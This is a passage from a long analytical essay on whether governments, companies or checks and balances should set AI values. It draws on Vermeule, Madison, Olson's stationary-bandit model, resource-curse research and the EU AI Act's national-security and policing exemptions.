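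Negotiation among governments also fills the main gap in the democratic argument, because nearly everyone lives under some government and so has a representative in the negotiations.

China's government also has a stake. Its Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that keep other countries from developing AI. China announced it on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened controls on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The principle may still be sound, but China would benefit from its adoption more than most countries.

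### What recognition proves

The problem with the sovereign argument is its use of the word "representative". Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign for a country without showing special authorization. Other states need this rule because they must know whose signature binds the country and can't investigate each government's popularity first. But the rule is designed only to identify who can sign, not to determine whether that person has served anyone's interests.

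Governments can accept a regime as a country's representative without thinking it is good for the people who live there, as they did with Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge regime caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians before Vietnamese troops drove it from the capital in January 1979. That autumn the UN General Assembly voted to let the regime's delegates keep Cambodia's seat. Many governments voted this way to condemn the Vietnamese invasion, and hardly any can have thought that the Khmer Rouge was good for Cambodians.

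The philosopher Thomas Pogge points out in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that such recognition lets any group able to seize and hold a country borrow money in its name, and that the people remain liable for the debt after the group has gone. Similarly, a ruler might accept an agreement on AI that allows models to help identify dissidents, and the dissidents would count as represented by the ruler.

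Sovereign equality also represents humanity unevenly. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same single vote as India, with 1.4 billion. In the Security Council, the Charter gives a veto to five states, including the United States and China.

Defenders can answer that sovereignty is meant to protect a people from outsiders who would overrule its government, not to certify that the government is good. That protection is valuable even under a bad government, because foreign rule is often worse. This is persuasive, but it supports a different claim, which is that a government may refuse an AI model or regulate it at home without being overruled from abroad. A government can have that right without being an authority on what is good for its own citizens, let alone anyone else's.

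### The reply that nobody authorised a company

Supporters of either version of the view can also compare governments with AI companies. A government may have only a partial mandate, or only the recognition of other governments, but an AI company has neither. Customers who agree to its terms of service allow it to set conditions on its own product, but they have not asked it to speak for humanity.

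This is a strong argument against companies, and it holds however well a company behaves. But it doesn't add to a government's authority over people outside its borders, such as a Brazilian who uses an American model and didn't vote for Amodei or Trump.

The objection also applies more strongly to a company that sets values for everyone than to one that turns down a particular job. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Yet he had told the company in February that his department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and Ellis said that the CIA was looking to spread its work across several suppliers. As long as other suppliers are willing, a refusal deprives the government of one product. It would become a veto if one company were far ahead of the rest, or if all the leading companies insisted on the same limits.

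Ben Thompson drops the appeal to democracy when he discusses a similar case. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, he writes, the United States will not tolerate a company that builds such power and insists on its independence. If the company doesn't submit, the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. He calls this argument "basic and brutal" and separates it from Luckey's case for democratic oversight, which he also accepts. It may be a good prediction, but it can't show that an elected government has any better right to decide, because a dictatorship would treat a defiant company the same way. Defenders of sovereignty can't use it either, since Thompson regards international law as "fake" wherever nobody can enforce it.

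## The view that every decision-maker has a stake and checks are the answer

Some people doubt that anyone, with or without a mandate, is fit to decide alone what AI should value. They argue that a search for a neutral party will fail because nearly everybody has a stake in how AI behaves, so the useful question is which arrangement of interested parties would do the least harm.

An AI system cannot be assumed neutral just because it has no shares or votes to gain, since somebody with a stake had to train it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is otherwise hopeful about AI in government, warns that a system claiming to settle such trade-offs without people risks "values laundering", in which value choices pass for neutral calculation. *Corporate Loyalty* notes that many developers tell the public either that their models are neutral or that they are working towards neutrality.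 xAI, for example, describes its Grok models as an attempt at a "politically neutral" system.

### Vermeule on judging one's own cause

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule calls the maxim against judging one's own cause a "misleading half-truth". He was writing about American public law, which often departs from the maxim. Many state legislators draw their own districts, and federal agencies hear cases they brought, under rules they wrote.

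Sometimes there is no neutral party. In 1816 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overrule state courts on questions of federal law. State officials worried that federal judges would use this power to extend their own authority. Justice Joseph Story replied that the last word "must rest somewhere", and that if the federal courts didn't have it, the state courts would be the final judges of their own authority. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a similar point about courts that strike down laws. Their defenders say a legislature shouldn't judge the limits of its own power, but the court then judges the limits of its own. Vermeule writes that letting each branch decide for itself only puts "several foxes in charge of several henhouses".

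In other cases a neutral party is available, but using it would do more harm than good. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 argued about who should set the pay of members of Congress. James Madison thought it indecent for legislators to "put their hands into the public purse". But he didn't want the states to pay them either, and Alexander Hamilton warned: "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Madison suggested tying pay to the price of wheat or something similar. Most delegates thought a fixed standard unwise or unworkable, and they let Congress set its own pay by law. They relied partly on the public to notice any greed, and Roger Sherman feared that legislators would pay themselves too little. A later amendment delayed any rise until after the next election.

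The delegates gave up some impartiality to keep Congress independent. Vermeule names other goods that can justify the same trade:

- **Cost.** In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because referees are expensive. Each player has a reason to be fair while the other can retaliate, but the calls get worse as the match nears its end.
- **Expertise.** People with a stake in a question have the strongest reason to learn about it. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then rule on the charges, largely because it thought that a complex society needed expert bodies of this kind.
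- **Energy.** An official with something to gain may be more likely to act at all, and the action may happen to be good for the public.

Expertise is probably the hardest of these to give up in AI. A security agency knows what its surveillance tools can do and a developer knows how its model behaves, so a panel of disinterested outsiders would have to rely on the bodies it was judging for much of its information.

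Vermeule would therefore ask whether a conflict of interest is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. He also points out that removing the decision-maker is only one remedy. Each chamber of Congress may expel its own members, for example, but only by a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a narrow majority to throw out its opponents. Similarly, a police force might keep the power to choose its AI tools but need someone else's approval to continue using them after two years.

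Most of Vermeule's evidence describes what American law does, and a practice can survive because it suits the people in charge. For example, legislators who draw their own districts are well placed to keep that power. Vermeule also gives no way to measure the goods he weighs, and admits that rule designers must rely on "informed guesswork". A government could cite expertise and independence to defend almost any exemption for its security services.

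### Madison on setting interests against each other

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of a series of newspaper essays urging Americans to adopt the new Constitution, Madison returned to the maxim that no one should judge his own case. He agreed that a man's interest would bias his judgment, and thought groups were even less fit to be both judge and party. Yet many laws, he argued, are in effect judgments about the rights of large groups, and legislators are "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine". When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, creditors and debtors are both parties, and the larger side will probably win.

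Madison thought that people would always form factions, by which he meant groups united by an interest or passion that runs against other people's rights or the common good. A government could prevent this only by abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. The public also could not rely on wise leaders to manage factions, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." He concluded that the remedy was to control the effects of faction, not to stop legislators from making laws.

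One of Madison's methods was to rely on the size of a large country, which contains so many different groups that no single one is likely to be a majority, and where people who share an unjust aim will find it harder to discover each other and act together. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he also proposed giving the members of each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the other branches. He wanted members of different branches to have as little say as possible in appointing each other and not to depend on each other for their pay. He still regarded elections as the main control on government and called these devices "auxiliary precautions".

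Vermeule reads the two essays together as a proposal to correct for a biased legislature by setting equally biased rivals against it. On this reading, a stake can make someone a useful check, whereas the parity argument counts a stake against whoever holds it. For example, a privacy regulator that gains prestige by catching the police breaking the rules has a reason to look for violations.

### Checks on those who set AI values

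Applied to AI, this approach suggests several arrangements that guard against different failures.

Recusal on particular subjects would keep a body from deciding the questions where it has the most to gain. An interior ministry might stay out of decisions about facial recognition but still help write rules on AI-assisted fraud. But the party with the conflict often decides whether to step aside. US Supreme Court justices rule on requests for their own recusal, and nobody can review their decisions. *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal* examines Justice Antonin Scalia's decision to hear *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a case about military trials for Guantánamo Bay detainees, although he had already commented on legal questions that seemed related.

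Courts can stop a government from breaking its own rules and give injured people somewhere to complain. But they usually act after the harm, and some abuses are hard to prove. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could use it to investigate its opponents and ignore its friends. Each prosecution might look sound by itself, and defendants rarely prove that the government singled them out.

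O'Keefe wants Congress to act as a rival to the executive before an advanced AI system goes into use. His proposal would ban the executive from using most advanced AI in the areas most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence, until Congress approved the particular system by law. The president would have to tell Congress how the system worked, who could use it and what limits applied. Congress would employ its own AI experts so that it didn't depend on advice from the body it was checking.

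The proposal is meant to make up for a check that AI could remove, the chance that soldiers and civil servants will refuse an unlawful order. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular. Gridlock today leaves the executive free to use a risky system, but under his rule it would keep that system out of use. It would also block useful systems.

Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, also wants Congress to set the rules so that a defense secretary and a chief executive don't settle them by haggling. He imagines a different administration in 2029 that wants to drop xAI because the company won't support civil rights enforcement. He argues that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines the safeguards for military AI that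 members of Congress have since proposed.

A rival agency, such as a data protection authority with power over the police, could provide a similar check without a vote on every system. It would guard against a ministry judging its own programme if the ministry didn't choose the agency's leaders or control its budget. Vermeule doubts that such independence lasts long, because presidents tend to gain control of independent agencies through appointments.

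Having several developers with different rules prevents one set of values from reaching everyone. If a model plays down its maker's scandals, a user can ask a competitor's model about them. Davidson and Hadshar, two of the researchers who wrote about coups, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, they tentatively conclude that merging the Western projects would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. But having several developers also weakens good refusals because, as Rozenshtein observes, a government refused by one supplier can turn to another.

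Outside auditors can find what a decision-maker has hidden or failed to notice. *Corporate Loyalty* did something like this when it tested how models discuss the companies that made them. Auditors of a government's AI would need access to secret systems, and Hamilton's remark about paymasters applies to them too. They would also need someone to act on their findings. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes review boards that could withdraw permission for a government's AI system, and expiry dates for systems introduced in an emergency.

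### Checkers who want the same thing

A check works only if the checker wants something different from the body it is checking. Vermeule thinks Madison never explained why officials would fight for their institution instead of for themselves or their party. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged Madison on similar grounds in their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", arguing that the separation of powers depends on competition between the parties. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes the article as an attack on constitutional orthodoxy. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that the Church Committee investigated domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in 1975, when one party held Congress and the other the White House. Gregory Elinson's *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023) replies that conflicts within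 a party matter too. If governments share an interest in surveillance, a similar problem could weaken the checks between countries.

Even bodies with different interests may not improve each other's behaviour. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues include lobbying, political donations and regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the industry it regulates) among the ways companies check the state, and surveillance and coercion among the ways the state checks the people. These are checks in the sense that they give one party power over another, but they could easily make an AI system's values worse.

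People outside every institution have a more basic problem, because Madison's protection for minorities depends on a society having many interests and on those interests having some political weight. The 1790 census counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people in the United States, and the rivalry between branches and factions did not protect them.

Foreigners can't vote in congressional elections, so giving Congress control over military AI would give no say to most of the people the weapons might kill. Checks may still protect them by accident, as when a company objects to spying because it would lose customers abroad. Another option is to include more governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours a coalition of democracies, partly because its members would probably insist on checks and balances. A coalition would help people in the member countries, but not people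 elsewhere.

Future people can only have someone speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, but Welsh ministers make the appointment.

### Weak checks and the empty chair

Defenders of checks can reply that a flawed arrangement is still better than none, because without one, whoever trains the models would set AI values.

American courts have a similar doctrine, the rule of necessity. Aaron Bayer quotes it in *The Rule of Necessity* (2007) as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". Federal judges have used it to hear cases about their own salaries, since every other federal judge would have the same interest in the result. Vermeule isn't convinced that these cases were necessary. He suggests that if no unbiased court can hear a case, perhaps the case should not go ahead and the judges should take their complaint to the politicians.

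His doubt carries over to AI. Users can choose for themselves how blunt a chatbot should be, so nobody has to decide that for the whole world. But a user's choice can't settle whether a model should help the police follow somebody else through a crowd. The empty-chair reply works for questions like this, where one person's choice affects another. Even then, it shows only that some check is better than none, not whether a ministry, a court or a company should decide. A weak check can also do harm, for example when a review board that never refuses anything leads people to trust a programme they would otherwise have opposed.

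### Where the three views part

Part of the disagreement is about principle: whether a stake should disqualify anyone, and whether an election or sovereignty can make up for it. But the three views also depend on matters of fact, and evidence bears on these questions:

1. Does a ruler with a large enough stake in a society end up serving the people in it?
2. When governments write laws and treaties on AI, do they exempt the uses in which they have most at stake?
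3. When a government and an AI company disagree about how the government may use a model, can anyone hold either of them back?
4. Do government rules on what AI models say protect the public or the government?
5. Does a government regulate an AI company more gently once it owns or funds part of it?
6. Do rival governments share interests that conflict with those of the people they govern?
7. Do elections correct governments' conflicts of interest?
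8. Can a government that promotes and uses AI keep its oversight of AI independent?
9. Are companies or citizens' assemblies any less conflicted?

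## When a stake makes a ruler serve others and when it does not

A stake can bring a decision-maker's judgment closer to the interests of the people affected, although the parity argument assumes it does the opposite. Passengers are glad that their pilot also wants to land safely, and nobody asks the pilot to step aside because of it. If a government's fortunes depend on its people's in the same way, its stake might be a reason to trust it.

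### Hobbes and the stationary bandit

Thomas Hobbes made this case for kings in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan* (1651). He shared the suspicion behind the parity argument that anyone who acts for the public also has private interests, and will usually put them first when the two conflict. He concluded that the public does best under a ruler whose private interests rarely conflict with the public's. In a monarchy, he wrote, "the private interest is the same with the publique", because a king's riches, power and honour come only from those of his subjects. A corrupt member of an assembly, he argued, might gain more from betraying the country than from its prosperity.

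Hobbes had taught mathematics to the future Charles II in exile, so he was not neutral about kings. He admitted that a king could take everything a subject owned to enrich a favourite, but thought an assembly could do the same.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) recalls reading about a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson was a democrat, but he conceded that an owner has a reason to look after his property.

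Olson's theory starts with bandits. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take part of people's income every year, and he collects more if he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. He will also pay for public order and other things that benefit everyone when the extra tax revenue covers their cost. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

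Olson called this kind of stake an "encompassing interest", meaning a stake in a society large enough that its holder loses by harming it. It gives a ruler a reason to serve his subjects, but only up to a point. If he collects a third of any increase in the country's income, he will spend on public goods until his last dollar adds three dollars to that income. He will turn down a project that costs one dollar and adds only two.

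The same self-interest makes the settled bandit tax as heavily as the government in Brennan and Buchanan's model. Olson thought the villager's comparison failed on this point, because a king who owns the whole country can overcharge for everything in it, including his subjects' labour. Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle. Locke had made a similar comparison to a farmer to warn people against absolute monarchs.

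### How much a ruling group takes

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turned the theory into a mathematical model that covers democratic majorities as well as autocrats. Leaving aside spending on public goods, the part about taxes works as follows.

The group in power earns a share F of society's income through ordinary work and investment. It also sets a tax rate t and keeps the revenue. Taxes discourage production, so let r(t) be the fraction of potential output that people still produce when the rate is t. The group chooses t to maximise its total income:

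F(1 − t)r(t) + t·r(t)

The first term is the group's own earnings after tax, and the second is the tax revenue. A higher tax rate takes more from everyone else but reduces the output from which the group earns its income, and the group loses more from that reduction when F is larger.

To get numbers, suppose that output falls in step with the tax rate, so that r(t) = 1 − t. This formula is chosen only to keep the arithmetic short. The best rate for the group is then

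t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

as long as F is no more than one half. Above that, the best rate is zero. If potential output is 100, the results are:

| Rulers' share of market income (F) | Tax rate they choose | Total output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 1/6 | 83 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

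An autocrat who earns nothing in the market takes half of what people produce, and stops there only because a higher rate would bring in less. A group that earns a quarter of market income takes a third. Compared with no tax, this group gains about 8 and everyone else loses about 42, so even a group with a fairly large stake may choose a very wasteful tax. A group that earns two-fifths of market income takes a sixth and gains less than 2. At a share of one half or more, any tax would cost the group more in lost earnings than it brought in. McGuire and Olson call a group with a large enough share "super-encompassing", and prove that it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

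The even split between rulers and everyone else and the threshold of one half both depend on the particular formula used for output. If the first taxes did only a quarter as much damage to output, a group would need 80 percent of market income before it took none of everyone else's.

The theory offers defenders of governments the kind of difference they need to answer the parity argument. The US federal government collects taxes worth roughly a sixth of the country's output, so it gains or loses noticeably when AI makes Americans richer or poorer. An AI company receives a much smaller share of that output. Olson wrote that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. Such a lobby has a reason to keep seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what its clients gain.

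But a security agency's stake may be more like the lobby's than the treasury's, because the agency gets most of the benefit of a larger surveillance programme and suffers little of the harm if people become afraid to speak or do business. The officials who choose what an AI system may do in policing often work for such an agency, so the state's broad interest in prosperity may have little influence on their decisions.

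People also want more from AI than income. A ruler who profits from productive subjects has a reason to want models that teach well and refuse to help thieves, but his profits give him no similar reason to want a model that helps his subjects organise a strike against him.

Even a ruler's interest in his subjects' income depends on how long he expects to rule. If he thinks only about the coming year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson argued that a ruler with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again. He also argued that nobody can fully trust an autocrat's promises, because no court can hold him to them. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had always respected property and contracts, and he believed that rapid growth under a capable dictator lasts for one or two reigns at most. He supported these claims with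 historical examples but didn't test them systematically.

### From one country to the world

McGuire and Olson modelled a single society. Their paper does not apply the model to humanity, but doing so as an illustration helps show how large a government's stake in the world would have to be.

The United States earns about a quarter of the world's income. Suppose it could set the terms on which everyone used AI, and let "tax" mean any use of AI that benefits the country but reduces the world's total income. With the same formula for output, it would still take about a third of that total. A country that earned 1 percent of the world's income would take almost half, nearly as much as a ruler with no market income. Hobbes's argument is therefore much weaker when the people affected live in other countries. A king may need his own subjects to prosper, but he can often do well while people elsewhere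 do badly.

The analogy leaves out trade, which gives a government a larger stake in other countries than its own income suggests. Foreigners buy more of its exports when they prosper, and a recession abroad can put its citizens out of work. The analogy also leaves out retaliation. A single government doesn't control the world as an autocrat controls a country, so others can ban its AI models, build their own or withhold materials it needs. Given both omissions, the estimate of a third looks too high.

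Governments and voters can have moral motives too. They send aid to countries that will never repay it, and some would refuse to exploit foreigners even if it were profitable. But the model also leaves out harmful motives. Olson thought that the harm autocrats do to society came mostly from their desire for military power, prestige and more territory. A government that wants to be stronger than its rivals may welcome their losses, and a larger share of world income does little to change that.

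A coalition of governments with half of the world's income would take nothing in this example. But the model measures a group's stake by its share of income, not population, so even a super-encompassing group isn't necessarily a good interpreter of humanity's interests. Several rich countries could earn half of the world's income while most people lived elsewhere, and a policy that raised total income might do nothing for people who earn very little.

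### If rulers no longer need their people

An owner's stake protects people only if his income depends on their doing well. Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and his agents took hostages and killed people to make villagers collect wild rubber. He needed their labour, but the rubber vines grew whether or not the villagers had schools, savings or healthy families, so he could profit while they starved.

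AI might let a ruler do without people's labour as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve human interests largely because they need people to pay taxes, fight and staff the administration. It draws on historical research linking mass schooling and wider political rights to this need. It gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies after about two generations.

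The paper describes several ways in which AI could weaken the tie. Governments could live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to develop their citizens' skills. As in the coup scenarios, fewer people would be left to refuse an order, and surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might struggle to use the courts against the state. All of this could happen without any government planning it, since each might adopt AI because its rivals were doing so or because it was cheaper than hiring people.

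Olson's reasoning shows why the loss of tax revenue could matter. Imagine that a government taxes earnings at 50% and can spend $10,000 training a pupil. If the training raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $40,000, the government gets $20,000 back and gains $10,000 overall. If AI can do most of the same work and the training adds only $10,000 to earnings, the government gets $5,000 back and loses $5,000. Its interest in the country's output may be as encompassing as before, but it gains less from training people because most of that output now comes from data centres.

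*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this reasoning to companies as well as states. It compares both to "rentier states", which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work. Drago and Laine predict that organisations that earn their money from AI will stop investing in ordinary people because they will get little in return.

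An obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that citizens would then depend on the government for their living while the government stopped depending on them, which would give it economic leverage over the people who were supposed to control it.

Neither work shows that this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume both uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. AI has kept progressing so far, but the loss of power doesn't follow automatically. Rich democracies already spend much of their budgets on pensions and health care for retired people, partly because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that these states still need the pensioners' children to work and fight. Nobody has yet seen how a democracy treats its voters when it needs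 hardly anyone's labour.

### What happened in oil states

The closest available evidence is about countries that depend on oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He used 2,183 yearly observations from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and controlled for income, earlier political regime, the Muslim share of the population, world trends and membership of the group of rich industrial countries.

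Ross estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports equaled about 45 percent of the economy, would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs more people and sends less of its income straight to the state.

The damage was also greater in poor countries. For a country of twenty million people, Ross's model predicted that $10 billion a year in new oil exports would lower its score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He noted that large oil discoveries seemed to have done no such harm in Norway, Britain or the United States.

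His evidence on taxes is less impressive. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, but including those taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Oil states spent more on their armed forces, but this explained at most a small part of oil's effect. These findings give some support to the idea that governments listen to the people who fund them, but the tie looks weaker than the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires.

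Ross reported a further weakness of his main result in a footnote. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Countries with oil may have differed from the others in lasting ways that had little to do with oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data on 163 countries going back to 1800, they controlled for lasting differences between countries and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Their main estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 tended to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

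Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that both sides were partly right. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hold back democracy only around 1980. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments in developing countries had seized foreign oil companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate they cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

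Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at nearly the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent a year for autocracies without oil and 1.56 percent for those with it. If those rates held for twenty years, about 53 percent of the autocracies without oil would become democracies, compared with 27 percent of those with it.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and the size of the effect depends on when the new period is assumed to begin. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the period begins in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross had a historical reason to expect a break, but conceded that they couldn't prove the transfer of oil profits had caused it.

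Other researchers are not convinced that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. On balance, oil money seems likely to have hindered democracy in some autocracies since about 1980, but not in every country that has it.

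These studies also measure democracy, while Drago writes that resource-rich states do worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. A state can raise living standards without becoming more democratic. Kuwait gives its citizens free schooling and health care, and Ross tested, among other explanations, whether oil governments spend generously to quiet demands for democracy. People whose rulers no longer need them might lose their political voice long before their income.

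Advanced AI may reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does. A government that sells oil can do without taxing its citizens, but it still needs them as soldiers and officials, jobs that AI might do. For now, companies receive most of the revenue from AI, as they did from oil before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, the risk to democracy would grow as governments took more of that revenue, through taxes or shares in AI companies. But leaving the money with the companies wouldn't restore governments' dependence on their people, because wages would still be a shrinking part of what governments could tax.

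## How AI laws and treaties exempt military and security uses

Some of governments' largest stakes in AI are in warfare, spying and policing, and governments also write the laws and treaties that could restrict these uses. The main general AI laws and agreements so far all exempt some of them. If governments make rules for others that they don't accept themselves, these exemptions should show it.

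There may be good reasons to regulate a missile separately from a chatbot, so an exemption alone doesn't prove bias. Better evidence comes from who asked for it, who decides whether a system qualifies, whether the exemption covers private contractors, and whether other rules replace the ones it removes.

### "Exclusively" for national security

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems from the whole law, including its bans, when they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". For example, a bank could break the ban on social scoring if it refused someone a loan because of how they behaved in an unrelated part of their life, but the ban would not apply to a security service that used similar scores solely for national security to put people on a watchlist.

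The exemption depends on the purpose, whoever pursues it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it can therefore cover private operators to whom a government has given security work.

The word "exclusively" restricts sellers more than it restricts security services. Suppose a company sells the same facial recognition software to the police and to an intelligence agency. Because law enforcement is one of the software's purposes, the company has to make it comply with the Act. The police have to follow the Act when they use it, but the agency does not. A separate version built only for the agency falls outside the Act, but if the agency later lent it to the police, the police would have to make sure it complied. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that settles these cases.

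Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that security agencies often depend on commercial developers, who may not find it profitable to build one version of a system that follows the Act and another that doesn't. If so, much of the software that security services buy will meet the Act's product standards anyway, although the services still won't be bound by its rules on how to use that software.

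The boundaries of national security are also vague. The EU's Court of Justice defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Road safety, the running of the courts and ordinary public security fall outside it. The Court distinguishes public security from national security by how serious and immediate the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that nobody can apply this test when a product goes on sale, because a threat that is serious and foreseeable today may later become a general one.

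The Act doesn't require a government to get approval before it treats a use of AI as a matter of national security, or to record that it has done so. Regulators can object and the Court makes the final decision, but neither can act until someone discovers what the government has done.

### Police and border agencies

The Act does not exempt the police in this way, and one of its best-known bans applies only to law enforcement. It covers "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban and its exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain crimes with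 a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Each use needs permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency the police may start without permission, but they must ask for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. A country that wants its police to use the exceptions has to pass a law first, and may make the conditions stricter. These rules come close to what Dennis Thompson meant by managing a conflict of interest under independent oversight.

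Other bans still allow some police uses. The ban on AI that infers people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so police and border guards may use such systems. The Act forbids using biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion, but exempts some sorting of this data in law enforcement. Police may not use AI to predict from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, but may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

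Police, migration and border agencies also get more secrecy than other public authorities, most of which will have to list their high-risk AI systems in an EU database that anyone can read. The European Commission's *Article 49*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, puts these agencies' systems in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can see. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the details that the agencies may leave out of their entries, including a description of the data a system uses and a summary of the assessment of its effects on rights. A regulator should receive that assessment by another route, so the secrecy mainly hurts journalists, defendants and researchers who want to know which systems the police have.

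This secrecy also covers AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, even if a private company operates it. Each country registers those systems nationally instead of in the EU database.

The duties on high-risk systems, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, border control and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that industry and national governments had complained about the timetable. The delay helps employers as much as the police. The amendments did not change the national-security exemption or the non-public register.

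The Act's rules for older systems are stricter for governments than for companies. A private system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The EU's own large databases on borders, visas, asylum and crime have slightly longer to comply. Under the current rule, as given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* described the delays as a total exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities. This overstates the exemption, because the Act's bans already apply to these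 bodies and new police systems face the high-risk duties from December 2027. But several of the databases mainly hold information on foreigners, who cannot vote for any of the governments that agreed to the delay.

### Other laws and treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 requires countries that join to apply it to their public authorities and to private actors working for them, but gives them more freedom in how they deal with other companies. Governments therefore accepted firmer duties for their own ordinary administration than they agreed to impose on business.

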